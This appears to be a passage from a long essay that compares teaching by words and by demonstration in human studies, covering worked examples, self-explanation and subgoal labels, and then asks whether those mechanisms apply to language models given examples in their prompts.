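Spoken advice can work without a demonstration when the learner already knows the materials. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) gave people five minutes to build a basket for carrying rice out of 13 everyday materials. In one condition, people who had already built a basket could talk to the builder but not touch anything, and the builder had not seen anyone else at work. Only one of these 50 baskets broke, compared with 10 out of 50 when builders had watched someone else, 14 when they had examined finished baskets, and 15 when they had worked alone.

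The baskets did not differ significantly in how much rice they carried, so the advice mainly made them sturdier. It may have helped partly because the advisers had tested their own baskets, whereas people who only watched a builder never learned how well that basket had performed. The builders could also use what they heard, since they knew the materials by name and the adviser was looking at the same half-built basket.

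A game on a screen lets researchers control what the teacher and the learner can each see. In *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), learners steered a robot to collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles were worth collecting, and their colour showed how much they were worth. After each round, the teacher either typed a message or replayed the round as a demonstration. Some teachers saw the same colours and shapes as the learner, while others saw only each object's point value.

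When both teacher and learner could see the colours and shapes, learners scored about the same with messages (100 points on average) as with demonstrations (98). When the teacher could not see them, learners scored 105 with demonstrations but 59 with messages, the same average as people with no teacher. Those teachers could not mention pink circles, so they wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which was little help once the objects had moved.

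Language did not outperform demonstrations in this game, but it taught learners something different. Only learners who got messages from a teacher with a full view gave the right weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape. Learners who saw demonstrations were more likely to pick up the simpler idea that circles are good.

In *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), learners who got messages did understand rules better than learners who saw demonstrations, and the advantage was larger for more complicated rules. The study's 208 pairs worked with objects that were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and the rules determined whether each object was worth plus or minus one point. The easiest rules depended on one feature, such as colour. Harder ones combined several, and one teacher explained such a rule as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes".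 Learners who saw demonstrations tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one. A trainee at the faulty instrument panel could make the same kind of mistake, because the expert's actions fit more than one rule.

A second experiment with 284 pairs hid the colours and shapes from some of the teachers. Messages again became much less effective, while demonstrations worked as well as before. One teacher compensated by typing the value of every object in every round, but most could not find a good substitute for the missing words. Demonstration, however, left learners to work out the rule for themselves, so when the rule was harder, they found the game hard even though their teachers found it easy.

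These demonstrations were fairly basic. In three-quarters of those in the second experiment, the demonstrator simply scored as many points as possible. People can demonstrate better when they set out to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, which Mark Ho and colleagues first published in 2016, people moved across a grid of coloured tiles, either just doing the task or showing someone else how to do it. Those showing it visited a wider variety of safe tiles and retraced their steps more often, an average of 1.38 times compared with 0.10. The stone tool tutors who slowed down and turned to give a better view also added information without using words. Comparing speech with a plain performance therefore underestimates how well showing can work.

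### How much of this depends on human language?

People already share a vocabulary when they start these games. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) simulated a similar game between pairs of neural networks that started with no common language. The teacher network received the point value of each colour and shape. It could send the student either ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, or two examples of the right choice among three objects.

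With three colours and three shapes, demonstrations worked better in games with point values that the networks had not met in training. As the researchers raised the number of colours and shapes to six each, the students with demonstrations got worse and language took the lead. The number of possible examples helps to explain this. With n colours and n shapes there are n² kinds of object, and an example shows three of them, so the number of possible sets is

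n²(n² − 1)(n² − 2) / 6.

There are 84 possible sets when n is 3 and 7,140 when n is 6, so two examples cover a smaller share of them as n grows. A general message, with a meaning like "red is good", applies to every set that contains something red. Yu and colleagues found signs that the networks were sending general messages about which colours and shapes were better than others.

The networks still had to learn what their symbols meant. Yu and colleagues trained each teacher and student together on 128,000 games, and rewarded them when the student chose well. By the end, the symbols carried information about colours and shapes that both networks could use. The simulation shows that language can become the better way to teach hard tasks once teacher and student share a vocabulary. The students whom Cataldo and colleagues taught by speech alone had only five minutes to connect the words to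 the craft.

### Talk over a shared piece of work

Outside the laboratory, teachers rarely have to choose between showing and telling. Sumers and colleagues note that demonstration is common in teaching music, dance, cooking, martial arts and medical procedures, even though all of these have large specialist vocabularies. The archaeologist Dietrich Stout studied stone adze makers in Irian Jaya, in Indonesian New Guinea. According to Putt and colleagues' description of that work, talk between experts and apprentices plays a large part in learning the craft, especially when the ideas are complex.

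Apprentices in such a workshop have the stone in front of them, so an expert can talk about a particular edge that both can see and touch. *The origins of language in teaching* (Laland, 2016) argues that words could first have acquired their meanings in situations like this. A tutor might say "here" while pointing to where to hit the stone, or "no, this way" while moving the pupil's body into position. This is an argument about the distant past, not an observation, but the speech-only tutor in the experiment by Cataldo and colleagues could not combine words with pointing or touch in this way.

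Pointing also prepares the learner for more abstract words. *The Archaeology of Teaching and the Evolution of Homo docens* arranges deliberate teaching in levels that demand progressively more of teacher and learner. The first are judging the learner's attempts and drawing their attention to something, followed by demonstrating, communicating concepts and explaining how the concepts are related. Once a tutor has pointed to a surface and shown what happens when a blow lands there, they can call it a platform. The learner can then follow a rule such as "use the last scar as your platform" without help.

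### What the words need

The evidence suggests that words add to a demonstration when the learner can connect them to something they perceive or already know. The screen games are the most direct evidence, because the messages stopped working when the researchers took away the shared view. The same should hold when a coach comments on a video of a player, or when someone gives a robot spoken directions.

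Words can fail to help even when the learner can see and handle what the instructor is talking about. The beginners who made bifaces could do both, but the words did not improve their tools. To help, the words must also supply something the learner lacks and can use at their current level of skill, such as a rule about which surface to strike next.

None of the stone tool experiments tested the condition directly. A researcher could test it by letting students handle a core and learn the names of its parts before teaching them by speech alone. If the condition holds, these students should make better flakes than students who hear the same instructions without that introduction.

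## Which explanations help people learn from worked examples?

The effect of an explanation is hard to isolate when a tutor is talking to someone chipping at a stone. It is easier to isolate in print, where researchers can give two groups of students the same solved problem, add a sentence to one group's copy, and test everyone on new problems. Researchers have run experiments like this since the 1980s, many of them in mathematics. The students in these experiments can always see the steps that the words refer to.

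### One equation, four versions

Georgia Tech's *Easy as 1, 2, 3! Really?* (2018), an article about the psychologist Richard Catrambone and his former student Lauren Margulieux, uses the equation 2x − 4 = 4x + 8. A bare worked example would show only the steps:

1. 2x − 4 − 2x − 8 = 4x + 8 − 2x − 8
2. −12 = 2x
3. −12/2 = 2x/2
4. −6 = x

The table shows three ways to add words to it. The labels come from the article, and the other two rows are illustrations.

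| Version | What the student sees besides the steps |
|---|---|
| Teacher's explanation | "Subtracting the same amount from both sides keeps them equal. We subtract 2x and 8 so that the x terms end up on one side and the plain numbers on the other." |
| Subgoal labels | "Isolate variable" next to steps 1 and 2, and "Simplify variable" next to step 3 |
| Self-explanation prompt | "Why does the solution subtract 2x from both sides?", with a space for the answer |

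Suppose the next problem is 6x − 15 = 3x/4 + 2x. A student who memorised the first solution as "subtract the x term on the left and the number on the right" won't find a number on the right to subtract. But the two equations have the same subgoals: isolate the variable, then simplify it. A student who knows this can collect the x terms on the left, get 13x/4 = 15, and find that x is 60/13. The subgoals are the hidden structure here, since the bare steps follow from them but don't include them.

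Catrambone points out that students can usually solve a close copy of an earlier problem just by putting new numbers into the steps they remember. Researchers therefore also test transfer, or success on problems that differ from the ones used in teaching. They call it near transfer when the differences are small and far transfer when they are large.

### Do worked examples beat practice?

John Sweller and Graham Cooper published what seems to be the first paper on the worked-example effect in 1985. They thought that skill in algebra depends on schemas, remembered patterns that connect a type of problem with a way to solve it, and that students learn these patterns more slowly when they have to search for a solution. Matuschak summarises the results in *Sweller, J., & Cooper, G. A. (1985). The Use of Worked Examples*, a page of notes on the paper. Students who had studied worked examples solved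 similar problems in about half the time taken by students who had practised for just as long, and made a fifth as many errors. But they had no advantage on problems that were even modestly different.

Later experiments did find transfer. *Student Learning*, Lee and Anderson's 2013 review of research on teaching methods, describes one that Carroll published in 1994. High school students learned to turn phrases such as "five less than a number" into expressions such as x − 5. One group studied 12 worked examples, each followed by a problem to solve, while the other group solved all 24 problems. The students given examples made fewer errors on an immediate test and a later one, including on transfer problems. They also finished sooner and needed less help from the teacher.

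To combine experiments that used different tests, researchers convert each result into an effect size. They take the difference between the two groups' average scores and divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread:

effect size = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of 55 studies and found an average effect of 0.48 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied worked examples would score higher than about 68% of the students who didn't. The groups still overlap a lot. A randomly chosen student who studied worked examples would outscore a randomly chosen student who didn't about 63% of the time.

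Results varied widely between studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the analysis, reported an average effect of 0.43. Its 185 effects ranged from −1.80 to 4.66, and 41 were negative. An estimated 94% of the variation was due to real differences between studies, and the rest to chance.

Barbieri and colleagues looked for features of the studies that might explain this. Worked examples helped both students learning new material and students practising material they had already met. Studies that used only correct solutions found larger benefits than studies that used any incorrect ones. However, the earlier analysis found no significant difference between types of example, so this result may depend on which studies are included.

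They also found that worked examples had a smaller benefit in studies that added self-explanation prompts. According to Learning and the Brain, which organises conferences for teachers, the researchers suspect that the students' explanations often weren't very good. Studies with prompts may also have differed in their topics, students or examples, so the comparison can't establish the University of Delaware's claim that the prompts led to lower performance. For instance, a study that asks students to explain what is wrong with an incorrect solution has both a prompt and an incorrect example, and either could make the benefit smaller.

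### Why do teachers' explanations add so little?

Most of these studies compared worked examples with practice, so they don't show what an explanation adds to an example. Lee and Anderson summarise a 2010 meta-analysis by Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl that measured this across 21 experiments. Adding a teacher's explanation to a worked example improved learning by an average of only 0.16 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

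The benefit was larger for conceptual knowledge, at 0.36, than for procedural knowledge. For our equation, conceptual knowledge includes understanding why the two sides stay equal, and procedural knowledge is knowing how to find x. The average effect in mathematics was 0.22, but the results in science and instructional design were unclear. Explanations also helped more when learners in the comparison group were not prompted to come up with their own explanations of the examples.

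Some explanations are hard to use. In an experiment by Ward and Sweller, tenth-grade students studied worked examples in optics. One group's examples had extra text separate from the solution, so the students had to work out which words explained which part. This group did no better than students who had only solved problems, and worse than students who had studied ordinary worked examples.

Even a readable explanation may give students a false sense of understanding. Gerjets and colleagues varied how much explanation came with worked examples in probability. Students who read longer explanations spent more time studying and felt they had learned more, but they did not score higher on the test. A teacher who asks a class whether an explanation helped could therefore get a misleading answer.

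Giving students an explanation can also keep them from doing reasoning that would have helped them learn. Schworm and Renkl taught student teachers how to design good worked examples. Some got prompts to explain the examples they studied, some got ready-made explanations, some got both, and some got neither. Ready-made explanations helped students who had no prompts, but students who had prompts did worse and produced fewer explanations of their own when ready-made ones were also available.

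Supplied explanations worked better in other experiments. Renkl gave some student teachers a button that displayed an explanation of the probability example they were studying. Having the button improved their far transfer but not their near transfer, and those who knew least at the start used it most. In an earlier experiment by Lovett, also on probability, supplied explanations led to better far transfer than self-explanation when students studied worked examples, but self-explanation was better when students solved problems instead.

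A teacher can also state a rule without giving a reason for it. Reed and Bolstad taught students to write equations for word problems about people working together. Examples alone worked better than written procedures alone, and the two together worked best. Fong and colleagues found that rules and examples were equally effective for teaching people to reason about statistics, and that people who got both improved more than people who got only one. Adding a rule that tells students how to adapt an example can therefore help.

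### Explanations that students write themselves

Interest in self-explanation grew out of a 1989 study by Michelene Chi and colleagues, who asked students to think aloud as they studied worked examples. The students who later solved more problems explained more of the examples to themselves and noticed more often when they did not understand something. They also spent longer studying, which could account for the difference. In a 1997 study, Renkl gave all students the same amount of time and still found that their results varied with how they explained the examples. The successful students either predicted the next step before looking at it or worked out the goal and principle behind each step.

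These studies can't rule out the possibility that better students explain more. To test whether explaining causes learning, researchers have to prompt some students to explain and not others. Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 such comparisons and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 71st percentile. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a review for teachers from the Technical University of Munich, lists the results in detail. The table gives the most relevant ones.

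| What the experiments compared or studied | Average benefit of prompts | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts versus no added explanation | 0.67 | 41 |
| Prompts versus a supplied explanation | 0.35 | 6 |
| Students studied a text | 0.79 | 14 |
| Students solved problems | 0.48 | 20 |
| Students studied worked examples | 0.36 | 8 |
| Students with prompts took longer | 0.72 | 16 |
| Both groups took equal time | 0.41 | 5 |

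Prompts to explain had a smaller advantage over supplied explanations than over no explanation. The advantage over supplied explanations comes from only six comparisons, and Wittwer and Renkl, who looked only at worked examples, found no clear difference between prompts and supplied explanations. Some of the overall benefit may also come from extra study time, because students who write explanations usually take longer. The benefit did not differ significantly between tasks or between study times, but the average with equal study time is probably a better estimate of the effect of explaining itself.

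The average for worked examples seems to conflict with what Barbieri and colleagues found. The comparisons Bisra and colleagues collected are better evidence on the effect of prompts, because each had a group with prompts and a group without. Prompts probably help students learn from worked examples on average, though less than they help with some other material. In mathematics lessons where students write poor explanations, prompts may well not help at all.

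In an experiment by Hausmann and VanLehn, some students explained worked examples for themselves, while others paraphrased explanations of the same examples that the researchers supplied. Both groups had to write something, but the students who produced their own explanations learned more. In another experiment, Aleven and Koedinger had students using a computer program that taught geometry type the name of the principle that justified each step, and the program told them whether they were right. These students understood the material better and transferred it better than students who only solved the problems. The principle's name is only a few words long, but a student has to know why the step is allowed in order to choose it.

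Teachers can ask children for explanations and still give them other help. Bethany Rittle-Johnson studied third- to fifth-graders who were learning what the equals sign means. Many children think it means "write the answer here", so they make mistakes on problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + □. A teacher taught some of the children a correct procedure, while the others had to think of one. Half of each group also saw one right and one wrong answer from other children and explained why each was right or wrong. Teaching and explaining both helped, and children who got both gained from each. The teacher gave a procedure but left the children to find the reasons, whereas Schworm and Renkl's explanations included the reasons. That may be why the two kinds of help added up in Rittle-Johnson's experiment but interfered with each other in Schworm and Renkl's.

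The audience for an explanation may also matter. *Learning by writing explanations* (Lachner, Jacob and Hoogerheide, 2021) compared students who wrote explanations for themselves with students who wrote them for an imaginary fellow student. In a laboratory experiment with 147 people, neither kind of writing improved learning. In a second experiment, 50 students tried every method, and only explaining to themselves improved transfer beyond the control conditions. Lachner and colleagues suggest that writing for someone else takes up effort that could go into understanding. But they also cite an experiment in which children who explained a solution aloud to their mothers did better on transfer problems than children who explained it to themselves.

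### Labels for groups of steps

A subgoal label shows students which steps belong together and what they achieve, but leaves them to work out how. In three experiments, Catrambone (1994), in *Improving examples to improve transfer to novel problems*, tested whether examples that emphasised a subgoal helped people solve new problems that had the same subgoal but needed a different way to reach it. People who had studied those examples were more likely to solve the new problems than people who had not learned the subgoal. This test is harder than the one Sweller and Cooper's students did well on, because copying the old steps does not work.

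A label could serve as a brief explanation, or it could mark steps as a group and leave the student to wonder why they belong together. Catrambone's later work supports the second possibility. According to Lee and Anderson, he found in 1998 that students who see a label over a group of steps try to explain the group's purpose to themselves. If so, a label is partly a self-explanation prompt that also indicates what to explain. In another experiment, on word problems about people working together, he labelled the parts of the equation that stood for rates and times. Students who saw the labels were better at adapting the equation to new problems. Adding a sentence about the different forms those parts could take made no reliable difference.

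In computing, Margulieux, Guzdial and Catrambone (2012), in *Subgoal-Labeled Instructional Material Improves Performance and Transfer*, taught beginners to make phone apps. Those whose materials had subgoal labels did better on new tasks. Earlier studies had been short, but Margulieux, Morrison and Decker (2020), in *Reducing withdrawal and failure rates in introductory programming*, used labelled examples throughout a university course. Students with the labels did better on the first assessments. Their average exam scores were no higher, but fewer of them failed or dropped out. The labels seem to have helped mainly the students who were likely to struggle, which is valuable in a subject where up to half of a class can fail or drop out.

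How much labels help depends on where a teacher puts them. Margulieux told Georgia Tech that labelled examples had improved learning in every subject tested so far. Adding labelled text to the examples helped further in programming but not in some other subjects, and the researchers did not yet know why.

Someone also has to identify the subgoals before writing the labels. Catrambone does this by having experts go through a procedure in minute detail, which many of them find overwhelming because the steps have become second nature. Margulieux and colleagues note that programming instructors, too, tend to have only tacit knowledge of the small steps they no longer think about. Finding a good label, even one of only two words, can take as much work as finding the decisions that surgeons left out of their lessons.

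### Comparing two solutions

Students can also discover structure by comparing examples, with few words from the teacher. Dedre Gentner and colleagues, among others, have emphasised comparison as a way to improve transfer. Rittle-Johnson and Jon Star tested it in school algebra in 2007, using equations such as 3(x + 1) = 15. A student can multiply out the bracket to get 3x + 3 = 15, subtract 3 and then divide by 3. Dividing both sides by 3 first gives x + 1 = 5, which is a quicker way to reach the same answer, x = 4.

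Seventh-grade students studied pairs of solutions like these for two days. One group compared the two solutions side by side, with the steps lined up. The other group saw the same solutions on separate pages and thought about each one in turn. The students who compared solutions became better at solving equations, used the quicker methods more often, and were better at adapting them to new problems. The two groups did not differ in conceptual knowledge.

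Each group saw the same solutions, so the difference came from how the researchers arranged them and what they asked the students to do. A single solution to 3(x + 1) = 15 can make multiplying out the bracket look like a required step, and the second solution shows that it is optional. Similarly, in the example of the faulty instrument panel, a second repair could have ruled out one of the trainee's two rules.

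The choice of examples matters too. In a second study, eighth-grade students compared two methods for one problem, two different problems solved by the same method, or two nearly identical problems solved by the same method. Students who compared methods did best on both conceptual knowledge and flexibility. The other students saw only one way to solve each problem, so they could not see which parts of the method could be done differently.

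Comparing methods can also hinder beginners. In a third study, students who had tried to use algebra on a test beforehand gained the most from comparing methods. Students who had not tried it did worse if they compared methods than if they didn't. Lee and Anderson suggest that a student who already understands one solution can use it to make sense of the other, while a beginner has to work out two unfamiliar solutions.

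### When guidance stops helping

Worked examples have the opposite pattern, with beginners gaining the most. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues showed this in 2001 with trade apprentices from manufacturing companies who were learning to program controllers for relay circuits (circuits with electrically controlled switches). After a general introduction, one group practised on problems, and the other studied worked examples mixed with problems. The worked-example group did better at first, but by the end of the training the problem-only group was ahead.

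Guidance that helps beginners can stop helping, or even do harm, as they learn more, an effect researchers call expertise reversal. An apprentice who already knows how to do a step gets little from reading it again, and could have used the time to practise.

Brunstein and colleagues found something similar for a teacher's words and demonstrations. College students solved algebra-like problems in an unfamiliar graphical form, with spoken or written directions, a demonstration, both, or neither. Students with no guidance made the most errors at first, but on later problems they made the fewest and worked the fastest. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a quarter as many problems, about half of the students without guidance felt lost and wanted to quit, and those who continued did worse than the guided students. So learners may be able to do without explanations, but only if they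 get enough practice and don't give up first.

Researchers have therefore applied fading, the gradual withdrawal of support, to worked examples. With our equation, the student would first study all the steps, then get a similar example with the last step missing, then one with more steps missing, and finally an equation to solve alone. Renkl and colleagues found in 2002 that fading led to better near transfer than alternating complete examples with problems to solve alone.

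They removed the steps on a fixed schedule, which will be too fast for some students and too slow for others. In 2010, Salden and colleagues tried adjusting the schedule for each student in a computer program that taught geometry. As a student worked, the program kept estimating how well they knew each theorem, and used the estimate to decide when to stop showing the steps that depended on that theorem. Other students either had the steps removed on a fixed schedule or got ordinary problems with the program's usual help. On a later test, students with the adjusted schedule did better than both other groups.

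### Memory, missing knowledge or attention?

Sweller explains the worked-example effect with cognitive load theory. People can hold only a little information in working memory at once. A beginner trying to solve 2x − 4 = 4x + 8 must track the current line, the form the answer should take, the difference between them and the possible next moves. That leaves little capacity for noticing a general pattern. A worked example removes the need to search for the next move, so the student can attend to how the steps relate. An expert remembers the whole pattern as a unit and has capacity to spare, which would explain why the benefit disappears for experts.

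The best evidence for this comes from experiments that made the search easier without giving students more information. For example, instead of asking for one particular angle in a diagram, a teacher can ask students to work out whatever they can. Students then don't have to keep comparing their progress with a goal. In several experiments, people learned more when a problem had no specific goal, even though nobody had shown them a solution.

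Other evidence for the theory is weaker. Tuovinen and Sweller asked college students to rate their mental effort as they learned to use a database program. Beginners who explored the program on their own reported more effort and learned less than beginners who studied worked examples. But a task also feels harder when a student doesn't know how to do it, so high effort could be a sign of missing knowledge.

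The theory can also be hard to prove wrong. It distinguishes extraneous load, which is wasted effort caused by poor teaching, from germane load, which is effort that helps a student learn. Unless researchers measure the two separately, they can say that an explanation added germane load if it helped and extraneous load if it didn't, so either result fits the theory.

Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues think missing knowledge is the main cause. In their view, beginners struggle with practice problems because the problems don't contain the information needed to fill gaps in their knowledge, while worked examples do. More advanced students have fewer gaps and mostly need to become faster and more accurate, which practice helps with more. This fits Renkl's finding that the people who knew least used the explanation button most. It also suggests why supplied explanations add so little on average,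 since many students already knew the reason or could have worked it out themselves. This account is less able to explain why problems with no specific goal help, because removing the goal doesn't fill any gaps.

Attention could explain why the form of an explanation matters so much. Ward and Sweller's students had a worked example and extra information, but the layout made it hard to connect them. Jeung and colleagues had the opposite result. Their students learned more when part of a diagram flashed as a recorded voice described it, even though the flashes only showed where to look and added no information about the subject. Subgoal labels also direct attention, and Catrambone's longer statement about the parts of an equation did not improve on them.

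Attention and working memory overlap, since searching a page for the right part of a diagram also uses working memory. None of the three explanations fully accounts for Hausmann and VanLehn's result. Their students all had the same worked examples, but those who paraphrased supplied explanations learned less than those who had to produce their own, even though the supplied explanations contained all the information they needed. Constructing a reason seems to help people connect the example with what they already know, which is another cause to look for when the learner is a language model.

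## Do the causes of these effects exist in a language model?

We have little reason to expect a teaching method that works for people to work for a language model unless what makes it work in people has a counterpart in the model. If worked examples help beginners by reducing the load on their limited working memory, we have no reason to expect them to help a learner without that limit. If they instead help by supplying missing knowledge, they should help any learner who lacks it. Researchers have mostly tested this by putting examples or explanations in a model's prompt, where they are easy to change.

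### Working memory and written steps

Suppose someone is asked to start with 7, multiply by 6, subtract 5, multiply by 3, add 9 and divide by 4. To reach 30 in their head, they have to remember each intermediate result (42, then 37, 111 and 120) and the remaining instructions. Writing down each result removes most of the strain.

The instructions stay in a language model's text, so they aren't lost, but the model can do only a limited amount of calculation before each token. A standard model computes the probabilities for the next token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. If the stack has 60 layers and the model must answer at once, all five operations have to fit into those 60 layers, and so would fifty. If the model first writes "7 × 6 = 42", the next calculation can use the 42 from the text and has all 60 layers available again. With n tokens of working before the answer,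 the longest possible chain of calculation grows from 60 layers to 60(n + 1). Written steps therefore help a person mainly by storing results, while they help a model both by storing results and by allowing more calculation. Some experimental models repeat layers before writing a token, so this limit doesn't apply to every design.

If this is right, an explanation should help more when the model writes it before the answer than after. Ye and Durrett (2022) tested both orders in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*. They gave models examples with explanations either before or after the answers, and the models replied in the same order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two OpenAI models of the time.

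| Model and task | No explanations | Explanation after the answer | Explanation before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: combine two stated facts | 54.8 | 53.6 | 58.5 |
| InstructGPT: answer questions despite misleading paragraphs | 53.2 | 51.5 | 58.2 |
| InstructGPT: judge whether one sentence follows from another | 56.8 | 59.4 | 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002: combine two stated facts | 72.0 | 81.1 | 86.9 |
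| text-davinci-002: answer questions despite misleading paragraphs | 77.7 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| text-davinci-002: judge whether one sentence follows from another | 69.1 | 69.4 | 75.6 |

The stronger model, text-davinci-002, always did best when it explained before answering. On the first task it also gained 9 points when it explained afterwards, which must be due to the explanations in the prompt, since its own came too late to affect the answer. On the other two tasks, explanations helped only if the model wrote one before answering. InstructGPT lost 15 points on the third task by explaining first, so extra calculation can also make a model less accurate. Two other models, OPT and GPT-3, gained little or did worse.

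Newer reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, also depend on writing. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 128 worked examples in the prompt of Qwen3-14B and tested it with its thinking mode on and off. The model solved 73.1% of geometry problems with thinking on and 65.8% with it off, but it scored the same either way on a set of detective-story questions.

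Strong models can do short chains of reasoning in a single pass. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to keep track of fruit names arranged in a graph and name the fruit two steps to the right. With its reasoning switched off and instructions to reply with one item, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right after 32 examples.

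Language models have something like overload. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, gave five small open models the same problems in clearer and more confusing forms. Mixing together the sentences of several word problems lowered average accuracy on the target problem from 89.5% to 55.1%, although no sentence was removed. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) compares this kind of limit to human working memory and calls it an "attention budget".

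The comparison has limits. When Gupta and colleagues also asked the models to remember a sequence of three words, accuracy on word problems did not fall (88.3% without the words and 88.5% with them), perhaps because the words were still in the text. Counting keywords, which takes calculation, lowered accuracy by 6 points. But remembering the words did lower accuracy by 6.5 points on analogy puzzles, where the models had to work out a rule from examples. Those puzzles are the closest to learning of the three kinds of problem in the study.

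In Sweller's theory of learning, a beginner who is searching for the next step has less capacity left to notice a pattern. Training a model involves no such tradeoff. In fine-tuning, the model doesn't search, because the training program supplies the correct text up to each position. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out solutions, but the program adjusts the weights afterwards in a separate calculation. A worked example therefore can't help training by freeing capacity for learning, so any benefit must have another cause.

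### Steps that a bare answer leaves out

Koedinger's explanation, that examples supply missing knowledge, applies more easily to language models. A training record that gives our sum and the answer 30 leaves out four intermediate results. Suppose a model gives 30 a probability of 0.05 when it must answer immediately, but gives each of the five written steps a probability of 0.9 given the correct earlier steps. The probability that it writes the whole solution correctly is then 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The written steps are also useful elsewhere, because 7 × 6 appears in many sums while this chain of five operations almost never does.

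If this account is right, guidance will help most when it contains something the learner couldn't have supplied. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, tested expert-written guides to practical tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and manufacturing. AI agents with access to files and software attempted 30 tasks five times each, with or without a guide. The guides raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 31.3% to 67.3%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash's from 26.0% to 50.7%.

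Xu and Wu also tested the guides rewritten as general principles, procedures or detailed checklists, and the differences were small and uncertain. Adding a worked example to the procedures changed success by 0.7 points for one model and 1.3 for the other. By contrast, the students whom Reed and Bolstad taught to write equations did best with both procedures and examples. With only 30 tasks, Xu and Wu could easily have missed an effect of 5 points. Still, having the knowledge clearly affected the models' success much more than its form did.

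If models use the steps in an example, the wrong steps should also help less. Chung and colleagues kept every question and answer in the prompt but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, Qwen3-14B's geometry score fell from 73.1% to 70.6%, and a smaller model's fell from 67.0% to 65.8%. Chung and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the models absorb procedures. But the drops are only about 12 and 6 problems out of 479, and both models kept most of their scores without the right solutions.

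Solutions written by people may also omit steps that a model needs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, points out that human answers often leave out reflection and checking. A mathematician who writes up a proof rarely mentions doubting a line and testing it on a small case, just as the surgeons left decisions unspoken.

### Which features matter

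A student can use a label such as "isolate variable" to see which steps belong together. In a language model, "attention" is a calculation that sets how strongly each earlier token affects the current one, which is different from a student's attention. Guidance can still change which features of a problem influence a model's answer. If it does, some accurate examples should do harm by making the wrong features prominent.

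Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, found that they do. Their models judged whether sentences were positive or negative after seeing 32 labelled examples. The researchers replaced some examples with negated versions such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", which they correctly labelled negative. The more they replaced, the worse the models did on ordinary sentences, sometimes worse than with no examples. Qiu and colleagues think the prompt made reversing the meaning look like part of the task. They found similar results with arithmetic problems about counting marbles when the examples also gave the marbles' weight. The effect was larger in smaller models.

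In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, unrelated problems in the prompt did more damage when they resembled the target problem but needed a different operation or rule. The exception was a task in which the question named the objects at each end of the relevant chain of facts. Such names can prevent confusion by identifying the right sentences, much as pointing identifies the right edge of a stone.

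None of these experiments tests subgoal labels the way Catrambone did. A researcher could do so by writing two sets of prompts with the same solved problems, labeling the subgoals in only one set, and testing the model on problems that share those subgoals but need different steps.

### Concepts the learner already has

The instruction "Use the last scar as your platform" is useless to someone who doesn't know what a platform is. If models have the same difficulty, an explanation that helps a strong model may not help a weak one, and weak models should do best with explanations in terms they already use.

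Chung and colleagues had models write their own solutions to the example problems, then used those in the prompt instead of the dataset's solutions. The models did better with their own solutions, even in tests where every one of those solutions ended in a wrong answer. Their own solutions also worked better than ones written by a stronger model. The advantage was smaller for Qwen3-14B than for the smaller Qwen3 model, which fits the idea that a more capable learner can use a wider range of explanations.

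Alternatively, a model's own solutions may disturb it less because they resemble what it was about to write, which would produce the same results without any difference in understanding. *Beyond In-Context Learning* (2025) found that writing guidelines learned by a weaker model could often improve a stronger one, and suggests that the reverse may fail because the weaker model misinterprets the stronger model's guidelines. The same question of fit arises when developers train a model on explanations.

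### Do strong models outgrow examples?

DeepSeek reported something like expertise reversal when it released R1. It said, without giving figures, that examples in the prompt "consistently" made the model perform worse, so it advised users to describe the problem directly.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, compared weaker and stronger models on school and competition mathematics. Worked examples clearly helped Llama 2 7B and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They did not help most of the recent models, including the larger Qwen2.5 models, which scored about as well when the researchers replaced half of the words in the examples with "XXX". Earlier tests had shown a benefit partly because of a scoring error. The scoring program took the last number in a reply as the answer. Without examples, models put their answer in a box and sometimes wrote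 other numbers after it, but the examples taught them where to put the answer.

Examples can also harm performance. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models closely related problems with solutions written by R1. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models copying the examples and failing to extract the underlying strategy. In one case, the example ruled out certain neighbouring pairs, while the new problem ruled out three occupied chairs in a row. The model misread the new rule as a ban on any two neighbouring chairs being occupied.

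Their illustration of copying is less convincing. The problem asks about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. They criticise the model for concluding that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18, but this conclusion is correct. All eight digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums must be even. Divisibility by 11 requires the difference to be a multiple of 11. It can't be 22, because no four of the digits add up to 29, so the two sums are equal.

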